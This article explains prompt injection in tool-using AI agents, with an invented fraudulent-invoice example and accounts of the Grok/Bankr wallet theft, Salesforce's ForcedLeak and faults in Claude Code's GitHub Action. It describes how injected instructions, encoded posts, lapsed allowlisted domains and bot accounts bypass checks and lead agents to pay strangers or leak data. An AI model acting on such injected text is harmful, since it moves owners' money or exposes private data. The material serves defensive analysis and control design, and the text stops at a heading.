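# Prompt injection and the path from text to action: triggers, parsers and permissions in AI agents

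## How an agent turns text into an action

A large language model is a program that continues text. By itself, it produces only text, which a person can use or ignore. An *agent* is a language model with tools, which are functions for reading mail, editing files, running commands or paying bills. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a *tool call*, and the surrounding software runs the function. The supply of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on what agents may do and on whose behalf, cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all dated between November 2024 and February 2026.

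Agents read text that strangers can write, such as emails, web pages, bug reports and replies to public posts. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A successful injection yields a bad answer if the model can only produce text, but it can send money or delete files if the model has tools. There is no general fix. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), considers prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem that has become more dangerous as agents gain the ability to act.

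### One invoice, eight stages

In an invented example, the owner of a small firm has an assistant that watches the accounts inbox. It can read mail, look up suppliers, send replies and pay invoices. An outsider emails an invoice for $4,800 in the name of a supplier the firm uses. Under the total, the sender has added a note to the assistant, falsely claiming that the owner has already approved the bill and that the money should go to a new bank account.

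Eight stages separate the arrival of that email from any movement of money, and strangers have a different degree of influence over each.

| Stage | What decides | What it takes as given | Who can write its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule in the mail software | That a message in this inbox deserves a run | Anyone who has the address |
| Context assembly | Application code that joins several texts | That labels will keep the texts apart | The firm, the owner and the sender |
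| Model | Weights learned in training | The whole context, in varying degrees | The firm, the owner and the sender |
| Parser | Code that reads the model's output | That the output reflects the owner's wishes | The model, and through it the sender |
| Permission check | Credentials and access rules | That whoever holds the credential acts for the owner | Administrators write the rules; the model supplies the request |
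| Execution policy | Rules about this one action | The records it compares the action with | Administrators write the rules; the model supplies the arguments |
| Execution | The bank's software | That someone has already checked the order | The agent's software, which passes on the approved call |
| Output | Settings for where results go | That the recipients may see them | The model, and through it the sender |

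The trigger is the event that starts a run. Here every new message is a trigger, so any stranger can start the agent. On public platforms, a mention, reply or comment can do the same. These are *social triggers*, events in a public or shared channel that start an agent, and they let a stranger choose when the agent runs as well as what text it receives. If the firm had the assistant run only when its owner asked, fewer people could start it, but it could still read a stranger's email in the inbox.

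Application code next builds the *context*, the full text that the model will receive. It joins the firm's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the owner's request and the email, and labels each piece with its role, such as system, user or tool. At this point the software still has an exact record of which piece came from the stranger. Unless it saves that record elsewhere, only a label inside the text will indicate the source after this stage.

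Suppose the note works, and the model outputs a request to pay $4,800 to the new account. No money has moved yet. The parser turns the output into a structured command, with "pay invoice" as the action and a supplier, an amount and an account number as its arguments. The technology publisher O'Reilly, in an essay on agent security, insists that consequential actions arrive in a fixed format, because only another language model can interpret free prose, and that would bring the uncertainty back. But a successful parse proves only that the command is well formed, not that the account number came from the owner rather than a fraudster.

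The permission check compares the command with the credentials the firm gave the assistant in advance. The command passes because the assistant holds a payment credential, which it needs to pay bills. Such credentials tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the task, the permitted recipient or the person who delegated the work. A permission to pay bills has the same gap.

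The execution policy is a set of rules that software applies to each proposed action just before it runs. The software then allows the action, refuses it, or asks a person. A rule might cap the amount or require the account number to match the supplier's entry in the firm's own registry. In this case, the fraud can be told apart from a genuine bill only at this stage, because no other stage compares the new account number with a record that the stranger did not write. If the firm has no such rule, the bank receives a valid credential and a well-formed order, and pays.

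The output stage is easy to overlook. The assistant may confirm the payment to the sender, post a reply or write a log, and any of these can leak private information outside the firm. An agent's output can also trigger another agent, as in the Bankr theft, where a public reply from one agent led another to transfer money.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything difficult about this pipeline starts at the model. A model receives its context as one sequence of *tokens*, which are fragments of words that the software has converted to numbers. From the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it computes a probability for every possible next token,

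$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

after which the software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Nothing in this function records who wrote each token. The role labels are tokens as well, and their force comes from training, in which developers reward the model for ranking the firm's instructions above text that a tool has fetched. Training of this kind makes obedience to a stranger less likely. It does not rule obedience out, in the way that an operating system rules out an ordinary program writing to protected memory.

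The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data field early and make the database run the rest of the input as a command. In both attacks, a developer has joined trusted and untrusted text and passed the result to software that acts on it. But SQL has a grammar that makes a complete fix possible. In a *parameterised query*, the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately. The database never parses that input as a command, whatever characters it contains.

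In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security engineers who rely on the analogy with SQL injection will choose the wrong defences. A language model has no internal boundary between data and instructions that a fix could enforce, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent of the parameterised query. Filters that block known bad phrases also work poorly, because an attacker can always rephrase. In the invoice example, the amount, the due date and the false note about a new account are all plain English from the same sender. The assistant has to act on some of this text, but no punctuation separates the useful part from the harmful part.

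Measurements inside current models cast doubt on whether better training could teach models to respect the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When a text had the style of one role and the label of another, the probes classified it by its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probes registered least confusion to 70% where they registered most. That is a correlation, but a separate test points to a cause. Rewriting the injected text to remove the imitated style while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%.

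Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may resist an injection, and the difference affects how to interpret any safety score. The model may identify the text as outside content, which would also protect it against new attacks. Or the text may resemble attacks from its training, which protects it only until someone writes a different one. They think current defences mostly rely on resemblance, and they cite human testers who routinely break models that score almost perfectly on benchmarks.

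Surapani and colleagues view training more favourably. They say it demonstrably reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions, and they want it as a first filter. Their objection is that some attacks still succeed, and an attacker can keep trying because sending more emails costs almost nothing. If each email has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

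### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Injection is *direct* when the attacker controls the prompt itself, as when a customer gives a shop's chatbot instructions that conflict with the shop's own. It is *indirect* when the attacker controls "a file, issue, webpage, email, or tool output the agent later reads" (*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, UT Austin course slides). The invoice is an indirect injection. Its victim is the owner, who did nothing unusual and may never open the email. Social triggers make this distinction less clear, because a stranger who mentions an agent in a public post writes both the request and the content.

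*Jailbreaking* instead targets the safety training that makes a model refuse to help with, say, a weapon. The software developer Simon Willison has argued for keeping the terms separate. Willison (2024) describes prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters. Paying an invoice is not harmful content, so a model that always refuses to produce harmful content could still pay the fraudster. Usage varies, though. Pillar Security, a security company, points out that OWASP's 2025 list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

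### History, 2022 to 2023

The security company Preamble reported the fault to OpenAI in May 2022, and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. In September, Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation task to follow instructions in the text it was meant to translate. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name now in use, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and hoped for a defence similar to parameterised queries. Within the week he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no reliable solution, and by April 2023 he thought such a defence would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. The first full treatment of indirect injection, *Not what you've signed up for* by Kai Greshake and colleagues, appeared in February 2023. It demonstrated attacks through retrieved content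 on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and described the danger for applications that can call other programs.

### The confused deputy

A much older fault describes the assistant's position better than SQL injection does. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 note by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory to save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

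Every component followed its rules. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the system and the user, with no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Likewise, the assistant in the invoice case has the owner's power to pay but is working from a stranger's text.

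Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it. For the invoice, the nearest equivalent would be a payment tool that accepts only a reference to an entry in the supplier registry, not an account number. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that any such design fixes the model itself. Designers can still limit the damage that confusion causes.

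Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, guide most attempts. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user operates with only the privileges the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, at the moment of use. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. On that view, the owner's decision in January to connect the assistant to the bank does not settle whether the assistant may make this payment in June.

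Least privilege is hard to apply to agents. David C relays a strict version, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger cannot pay bills from the firm's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could not either. The rule would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice that arrives by email, which is what the firm bought it to do. O'Reilly proposes attaching privilege to the action instead of the agent. The assistant has no standing power to pay, so it requests that power for each payment and receives a credential that exists only while the payment goes through. Security then depends on whatever decides each request.

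### Who delegated the authority, and where the content came from

Saltzer and Schroeder say that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This requirement is hard to meet for the invoice because the assistant, which has genuine authority, makes the payment call for a reason supplied by a stranger.

Surapani and colleagues deal with this by separating two structures. The *delegation graph* records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The owner and the firm give the assistant a task, the assistant may give part of it to a helper agent, and one of them calls the payment tool. Authority should narrow along the way and never widen. The *provenance graph* records where content came from and where it can flow. Here, the email body enters the context, and a number from it becomes an argument in the payment call. The mailbox belongs to both graphs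 because the assistant has authority to read it and strangers can write to it, and indirect injection exploits this overlap.

The payment looks fine on the delegation graph alone, but the provenance graph shows that the account number came from the sender. Software can track this by marking untrusted data and following the mark into the arguments of later actions, which is called *taint tracking*. A blanket ban on marked data would block every invoice payment, since the amounts come from outside, so the firm needs a rule for each argument. It might accept an amount from an email if it matches an order on file, and accept account numbers only from the registry.

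Surapani and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send salary data to an outside address. The check blocks both the salary lookup and the outgoing email, because the user delegated only calendar reading and because the arguments for both actions come from the invitation. Neither refusal depends on recognising the invitation as malicious, so the defender does not have to anticipate how attackers will phrase their requests, which is where filters fail.

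The outcome of the same trace depends on where the check sits. A wrapper around the email tool can inspect the recipient, but it has no record of the invitation and cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside address. Without more information, it must block all external mail or let this message through. Software that coordinates the whole run has the history it needs but misses any call that a helper agent makes by another route. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs checks in several places because no single position offers both a view of the workflow and control of the final boundary.

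### The test for an independent control

Some of these checks are much more useful than others once an injection has succeeded. An *independent control* is a check that can still block an action even if the attacker can make the model output anything. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action and that no action can bypass.

O'Reilly describes one such check, in which ordinary code compares each proposed payment with a ceiling of $50,000 and a registry of approved vendors, and requires a person's approval above $10,000. A proposed payment of $1.2 million fails, so no request reaches the bank, however persuasive the text behind it was. But the invented invoice, for $4,800 and in a real supplier's name, would pass all three conditions if the registry held only names. It would fail if the registry also held account numbers and an email could not cause the assistant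 to edit the registry.

A second language model that judges whether the payment looks dangerous does not qualify, because it reads text that the attacker can influence, and the attacker can write for both models. Willison's first post included Marco Buono's example of a detector that accepted an instruction addressed to it. A line in the firm's standing instructions telling the assistant to distrust emails also fails the test, because it depends on the model that the attacker is steering. Either measure may still be worth having if it lowers the attack success rate. A person's approval can qualify if the screen shows the amount and account from the parsed command instead of the model's summary of them, and if the person has not clicked through so many of these screens that they no longer read them.

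A control can pass this test and still fail if the records it relies on are out of date. O'Reilly recounts ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers placed instructions in the description field of a public web form. When an employee later asked the agent to process that entry, the agent sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's allowlist of permitted destinations, but the domain's registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

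## Grok and Bankr: a public reply that moved money

On 4 May 2026, Bankr's software sent a stranger 3 billion units of DRB, a cryptocurrency token. The tokens came from a wallet that Bankr had created for Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the stranger posted a message in Morse code, Grok published a plain-English version that tagged Bankr's account, and Bankr's bot carried out Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner. The stranger had not stolen a password or a private key, the secret number that signs payments from a wallet.

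In the invoice example, a single assistant read the email and could also pay. Here, one company's software read the stranger's text, another company's software could pay, and only a public post connected them.

### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr is an agent that trades and sends cryptocurrency when a user asks in ordinary language. Users can reach it by tagging @bankrbot on X, and Bankr lists sending tokens to someone's X handle among its standard functions. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's rule for Grok's wallet: "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." Bankr's co-founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

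The rule is reasonable for a human user, since normally only the owner can post from the account. But Grok's account exists to answer strangers, who have a lot of influence over what it posts. Once Bankr tied a wallet to that account, anyone who could get Grok to post a sentence Bankr would act on had partial control of the wallet.

Grok had become popular for naming tokens when, on 7 March 2025, an X user called domin asked it to name a new one. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB. BlockTempo (2025) reports that domin had told Bankr to launch the token once Grok replied. Bankr did so through Clanker, a program that creates tokens and pays the creator 40% of a 1% fee on trades. Grok's wallet received the creator's share. DRB traded heavily, and *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in fees by 14 March.

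Bankr acted on Grok's output from the start. Privy's *Welcome to the BankrBot era* (2025), a promotional piece by the company whose technology runs the wallets, described the launch as a viral success in which Grok itself had prompted Bankr to create the wallet.

### The theft of March 2025

The first loss came within hours of the launch. Peaster reports that a user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum network) in trading fees that day. BlockTempo reproduces a post from the same day in which 0xDeployer wrote that someone had "tricked" Grok out of the money. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok.

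ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* gives another reason for the cut-off, that users had launched 17 tokens through Grok. The two explanations are compatible. The developer ForkLog quotes also said that Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly or protect its funds. A post that Bankr's co-founder wrote on the day supports Peaster's account, so the earlier theft is about as well attested as anything in this story.

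Bankr therefore knew of the weakness fourteen months before the larger theft and had repaired it with a rule about one account. After the May theft, 0xDeployer told users that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded block on Grok's replies, to stop one language model from passing an injection to another, and that the latest rewrite did not include it.

### What the ledger records and what people reported

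DRB exists on Base, a *blockchain*, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can look up a transfer there, and no bank can reverse it. The ledger records addresses, amounts and times, but not why a payment happened, so most of the story rests on weaker evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 3 billion DRB left Grok's wallet for an outside address | The Base ledger, block 45543997 |
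| Bankr's software made the transfer after a post by Grok | Statements by Bankr, and Bankrbot's own public post |
| A membership token widened the wallet's powers | Press accounts, partly from posts on X; an undated Bankr page says such tokens give no membership |
| The instruction was in Morse code | Posts from around the time; the original is gone |
| A rewrite removed an older block on Grok | 0xDeployer's statement |
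| About 80% of the money came back | 0xDeployer's statement; DRB holders dispute how it came about |

The block number comes from John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, which adds that nobody has recovered the text of the attacker's message. CryptoSlate could not review it either. BeInCrypto and John mention Morse code only as one of several disguises that researchers have seen in similar attacks. Grok also posted an explanation of the incident, but this adds little evidence because a chatbot can assemble an explanation from other people's posts.

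The public registers of AI incidents add no independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* is based on two articles and qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* has an AI-generated description.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. John and BeInCrypto both give $174,000, or about six thousandths of a cent per token. The sources agree on the number of tokens, so their estimates presumably differ because they used different prices. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, and Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, says that the sale unsettled the price. The attacker may therefore have received an amount different from any of these estimates.

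0xDeployer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the other 20%. CryptoSlate relays reports that the attacker was keeping some of the money as an informal "bug bounty", the reward that companies pay people who report security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group of token holders, rejected that description and called it theft. They said that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If they are right, the recovery depended on the attacker's failure to hide his identity, which is not a reliable safeguard.

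### A privilege that anyone could give away

The membership token is the most unusual and least certain part of the case. In March 2025 Bankr was preparing Bankr Club, a paid programme for heavy users, with 1,000 *NFTs* as membership cards. An NFT is a unique blockchain token that its holder can sell or send to anyone. BeInCrypto, John and Rivera Campos all say that the attacker sent one to Grok's wallet and that it unlocked the power to make transfers. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified one in the wallet beforehand. Blockchain records should show whether the attacker sent the NFT, but John gives a transaction reference only for the DRB.

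It is also unclear what the token did. Rivera Campos, who writes for a company that sells security tests for AI agents, says that it let Grok's wallet bypass the standard transfer limits. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's own documentation, suggests a different role. According to this copy, Bankr silently ignores posts on X from users without paid access. If that rule applied on 4 May, the membership that came with the token allowed Bankr to act on Grok's post at all. But Bankr states on an undated support page that the original Club NFTs are commemorative and "do not grant membership". Either the company changed the rule at some point, perhaps because of the theft, or the press accounts overstate the token's role.

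If the majority account is right, the attacker raised the victim's privileges by giving it something valuable, whereas in most *privilege escalation* attacks, attackers raise their own. Letting someone else grant membership makes sense if membership is only a benefit, because nobody minds receiving a benefit. It is unsafe when the recipient is an agent that strangers can steer, because they can use any power the agent gains. Hardy's capabilities protect a deputy because whoever makes a request supplies the permission for it from their own authority. The membership token also carried permission, but it let the agent spend money that the token's sender had no right to touch.

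CryptoSlate proposes a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities. For a human customer, this could be one extra click to accept a membership while signed in to Bankr's site. That is a small inconvenience, though it means a surprise gift would no longer work immediately. Bankr now sells membership as a subscription, which also removes the problem as long as one user cannot buy it for another.

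### Where the sentence became an order

Nearly every component worked as designed. X delivered a message to the account it mentioned. Grok answered a request to decode Morse code, which is a reasonable thing to ask of a chatbot. Bankrbot detected a post that tagged it, turned the sentence into a structured command with a token, an amount and a recipient, and looked up the posting account's wallet. The wallet software produced a valid signature, and Base accepted it, as it does any valid signature.

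Grok's post became authority to spend when Bankrbot accepted it. Bankr's software correctly identified the account that had posted, then treated the account's identity as proof that the wallet's owner wanted the payment. That inference is safe for most accounts, but it was false for Grok, whose wallet hardly had an owner whose wishes could have counted. The delegation graph that Surapani and colleagues propose would have no person at the top here, because nobody at xAI had delegated any spending to anyone. Their provenance graph would trace the command back through Grok to a stranger.

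Grok also didn't need a payment tool, because Bankr turned its posts into tool calls from the outside. An inspector who listed the tools that xAI had given Grok could have found none that spends money and reasonably concluded that the worst outcome was an embarrassing post. Any agent that publishes text faces this hazard, because other companies can build systems that act on what it publishes, and its developer may never find out.

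Accounts differ on how far Grok went wrong. CryptoSlate describes it as a helpful decoder. According to the AI Incident Database, the user asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. Bankr said that a prompt injection got Grok "to issue a transfer instruction". Better training against injection might have helped if Grok agreed to pass on an order, but it would not have helped much if Grok only translated, because the request was innocent and the answer was correct. The post that could show which account is right is gone. In every account, Bankrbot accepted a stranger's words as the owner's, and Bankr could have prevented that regardless of what Grok wrote.

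Morse code made the headlines, but it may have mattered least. Peaster's account of the March 2025 theft mentions no encoding at all.

### Blocking other bots

As an immediate fix, Bankr restored its block on Grok's account and strengthened it. This block would have stopped the theft. It also counts as an independent control if ordinary code checks the account against a list before any model reads the post.

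The block on Grok's account is weak because it is a denylist. Bankr creates wallets for all accounts that interact with it, and Grok's is surely not the only one whose posts strangers can influence. A translation bot or a company's automated helpdesk would present the same problem, and nobody would think to add it to the list until after a theft. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a forgotten entry causes a refusal instead of a breach. The block was also a special case in the code, and it disappeared without anything visibly breaking when the developers rewrote the code. An automated test that posts a payment request from a blocked account and expects a refusal would have caught the omission before release.

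Blocking Grok deprives legitimate users of a popular feature, the one that created DRB. Bankr advertises itself as a financial service for AI agents, so blocking every automated account would harm it far more than blocking Grok alone.

After the theft, 0xDeployer also pointed users to a setting that disables commands from X replies for a single account. That would have worked too if someone had turned it on for Grok. But the wallet had no administrator at xAI, so it is unclear who would have done so, and the setting could protect an unattended wallet only if it were on by default.

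### Filtering decoded text

Rivera Campos recommends treating any translated or decoded text as a possible injection before it reaches a component that can act. CryptoSlate suggests that Grok decode and classify such material before replying, and strip out anything that resembles a tool command.

Neither company was well placed to do this. Grok's developers could see the encoded message, but they would need to know which phrases count as commands to every outside service that monitors X. Bankr accepts ordinary language, so its commands have no special format to look for. Bankr's software could recognize a payment order, but Grok had already decoded the message by the time Bankr received it, so the post looked like thousands of legitimate orders. Bankr states on an undated page that it screens every transaction for prompt injection and unusual patterns. If that screening existed in May, it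 failed to stop a transfer of 3 billion tokens to an outside address.

A narrower filter that deleted the @bankrbot tag from every Grok reply would have worked better. It could use plain text matching, without relying on a model's judgement. This would block the route used here, but it would make some of Grok's answers about Bankr clumsy, and xAI would have to add an entry for each new payment bot. A classifier that judges meaning would cover more cases, but it would not be an independent control, and it would sometimes refuse to translate a harmless message because it mentions money.

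### Recipient allowlists

An allowlist of recipients restricts where money can go, regardless of how an order is worded. If Grok's wallet had been able to pay only preapproved addresses, the transfer would have failed.

CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation at the time already described recipient allowlists, a read-only mode and limits on which internet addresses could connect. But Bankr's support page, *Protecting Your Account*, lists all of these as settings on an *API key*, the credential that a developer's program uses to connect. Someone who tags the bot on X uses no API key. So customers could restrict access through the API, but the theft came through X. Complete mediation is meant to prevent this kind of gap. The support page now also describes wallet settings that apply to every route. These include a list of permitted recipients with a waiting period, but the list is off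 by default.

The list does not restrict a steered agent that can add recipients to it. Two other providers of agent wallets have users make or confirm changes outside the agent. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets users read their limits through the agent but change them only in its own app. Circle, which issues digital dollars, emails the user a one-time code to confirm each rule. The code is not an independent check if the agent can read the user's email.

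The allowlist also needs maintenance. Bankr can send money to names registered in ENS, a directory that maps readable names to blockchain addresses, and those registrations expire. An allowlist of names could therefore fail as Salesforce's did in the ForcedLeak case. Storing addresses instead avoids this problem.

An allowlist is most inconvenient for the people who like Bankr best. Someone who pays the same three suppliers every month will hardly notice it, but it is unworkable for someone who uses the bot to tip strangers in a conversation, because the recipient is new every time.

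### Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much a successful theft can take. Bankr's support page now lists a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24-hour period. The $174,000 transfer was about 350 times that, so the limit either did not exist on 4 May or did not apply to Grok's wallet. Rivera Campos claims that the membership token lifted the standard transfer limits. If so, the problem was worse, and only the owner should be able to change a cap, because a stranger could remove this one by giving the wallet a token.

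Caps are also useful when nobody is attacking. John recalls an earlier case in which a bot built by an OpenAI developer misread a request and sent its whole holding, worth $250,000, to a stranger. A filter for malicious text would not have stopped the transfer, because the request contained none.

In a hypothetical example, a wallet holds $180,000. An attacker can make the bot obey any order to transfer money but cannot change the wallet's settings. The attacker takes as much as possible every day until someone notices. The owner wants to pay a new supplier $2,000.

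| Setting | Stolen on the first day | Stolen after 30 days | Paying the new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $180,000 | $180,000 | Immediate |
| $500 daily cap | $500 | $15,000 | Four payments over four days, unless the owner raises the cap |
| Recipient allowlist | $0 | $0 | One payment, after the owner adds the address and any waiting period ends |

An attacker would need 360 days to empty the wallet under the cap. If there were no cap and a thief emptied the wallet, the owner would still lose $36,000 after getting 80% back.

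The allowlist looks strictly better than the cap only because the table counts nothing except transfers. An attacker could also steer the bot into a bad trade, such as buying a worthless token that the attacker is selling, without any payment going to a forbidden recipient. A cap still limits that loss if it counts trades as spending, but it needs a reliable price for whatever leaves the wallet, and small tokens may not have one. Each control limits some losses that the other misses, so a careful owner would use both.

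A cap on transaction size inconveniences the owner when they make a rare large transaction. A trader who moves $20,000 at a time would raise a $500 limit or turn it off, and their exposure would then be roughly as large as their business requires.

### Confirmation, and wallets that nobody has claimed

CryptoSlate recommends that a person confirm each payment through a different channel from the one where the request arrived. The separate channel matters here because if Bankrbot had replied on X to ask whether the account holder was sure, the question would have gone to Grok, and the attacker could have prompted Grok to agree. Confirmation is useful only if a person gives it through a channel that the attacker cannot write to, and the software still needs good evidence that the click was genuine.

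Bankr did not build its product around asking users to confirm transactions. Its older guidance for developers warned that transactions submitted through one of its interfaces run "with no confirmation prompt". The documentation that HivemindOS copied gives an instruction never to confirm trades under $50 as an example of a preference the agent can remember. Like any standing instruction, such a preference offers no protection once an attacker is steering the model.

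Requiring confirmation delays users, and it would defeat the purpose of Bankr's scheduled orders, which run while the owner is offline. A cap helps by letting smaller payments go through automatically and holding larger ones until a person approves them.

But Grok's wallet had no person who could confirm a transfer, so a confirmation rule would have frozen its money indefinitely. That is probably the right result for an unclaimed wallet. Bankr could achieve it by letting automatically created wallets receive money but not spend it until someone logs in and claims them. Its web terminal already has users log in with their X account, so a human customer would only need to log in once. Tips to strangers would still arrive. Grok's fees would have accumulated until someone at xAI decided what to do with them, and no post by Grok could have moved them in the meantime.

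## Claude Code's GitHub Action: who may start the agent

Bankr's software acted on posts from any account that had a wallet. Anthropic set a stricter condition for its coding agent, Claude Code, on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. By default, only people a project trusts to change its code can start the agent. Between January and August 2026, researchers reported four faults that let other people start it or change what it read.

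### Issues, pull requests, workflows and tokens

A project on GitHub is stored in a *repository*, a folder of files with a record of every change. An *issue* is a page for discussing a bug or a request, with a title, a body and comments. A *pull request* is a proposal to change particular files, which the project's developers can accept or decline. GitHub lets anyone open an issue in a public repository that has issues enabled. Strangers can also copy the code, edit their copy and submit the changes as a pull request. Developers welcome such contributions because users find bugs that developers miss.

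Members of a project have roles that determine their permissions. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists dozens of permissions, four of which matter here. On a public repository, a stranger has about the same permissions as someone with the read role.

| Power | Read | Triage | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open issues, comment, propose pull requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply and remove labels | No | Yes | Yes |
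| Edit other people's comments | No | No | Yes |
| Change the code | No | No | Yes |

Projects automate routine tasks with *GitHub Actions*. A *workflow* is a file in the repository that lists steps to run when an *event* occurs, such as someone opening an issue. The steps run on a *runner*, usually a temporary virtual machine. A step can call an *action*, a reusable program that someone else may have written.

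Workflows need credentials to do useful work. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a *token* that works only for the workflow's repository and expires when the job finishes. Owners can also store *secrets*, such as the password for publishing a release. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it.

Before agents, a stranger who opened an issue could start a workflow but usually had little influence over its steps, because the project had written them in advance. Microsoft (2026) points out that this changes with an agent, which reads the issue and then decides what to do next, on a machine that may hold the project's credentials.

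### How a mention or an issue starts Claude

The Claude Code GitHub Action runs the agent on a runner in one of two modes. In interactive mode, as Anthropic explains, Claude starts when someone writes "@claude" in a comment, a review or a newly opened issue. In automation mode, the workflow file contains a standing prompt, and Claude runs on any event the file names. A project might use this mode to sort every new bug report. Both modes can use social triggers.

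The app that connects Claude to a repository can read and write code, issues and pull requests. A stranger who steered Claude could therefore make changes that GitHub would not let them make directly, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Anthropic's main defence is a permission check at the trigger. On issue and pull request events, the run fails unless the person who caused the event has write access.

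People with write access can already change the code, so they gain little by tricking an agent into changing it for them. This reasoning supports the rule only if the person who starts the run also wrote what Claude reads.

### The check that accepted any bot

RyotaK, a security researcher at GMO Flatt Security, published the first three faults on 1 June in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026).

The action's code first checked the name of the account that had triggered the event, and accepted any account whose name marked it as a *GitHub App*, a program with its own account. It looked up the permissions of all other accounts and accepted those with write access. The apps active in a repository are normally ones that its administrators installed, but anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open issues in any public repository. An outsider without write access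 could therefore pass the check by using an app.

Interactive mode also checked that the account belonged to a human, but automation mode did not. Anthropic used automation mode on its own repositories, including the one that holds the action's source code. RyotaK showed that a malicious issue could lead Claude to reveal credentials from the runner, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the code. An attacker who altered the action could have reached every project that used it.

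How quickly such a change would spread depends on how projects refer to the action. They can *pin* it to one exact version or follow a moving label such as "v1". *GHAgentCI* (2026), a November dataset of workflows that run coding agents, found that only 24% of references to vendors' dedicated actions were pinned. Workflows with unpinned references would load the altered code on their next run. However, a pinned project also misses security fixes until somebody updates the reference.

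RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days by adding the human check to automation mode. A project can still admit particular bots by listing them. The pull request that made the change, *fix* (2026), describes a different problem, in which rapid successive runs of Claude were getting users banned. A comment in the code gives the check's purpose as preventing loops started by bots, and Anthropic's documentation still gives that reason. Anthropic may have chosen this wording deliberately, because describing the vulnerability publicly would have helped attackers while projects were still updating. But a developer who thinks the check only prevents loops might remove it after preventing loops some other way. Bankr lost its block on Grok in much this way during a rewrite.

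The fix also keeps the original assumption for any bot that a project allows. Anthropic warns in *Security*, the action's security guide, that the action does not check an allowed bot's permissions. A project that allows all bots with a wildcard therefore reintroduces the vulnerability. OpenAI's equivalent action for its Codex agent has no such wildcard for custom bots, so projects cannot make this mistake. OpenAI's *Security* tells projects to list each trusted bot explicitly, which takes a few lines of configuration.

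### The example that let everyone in

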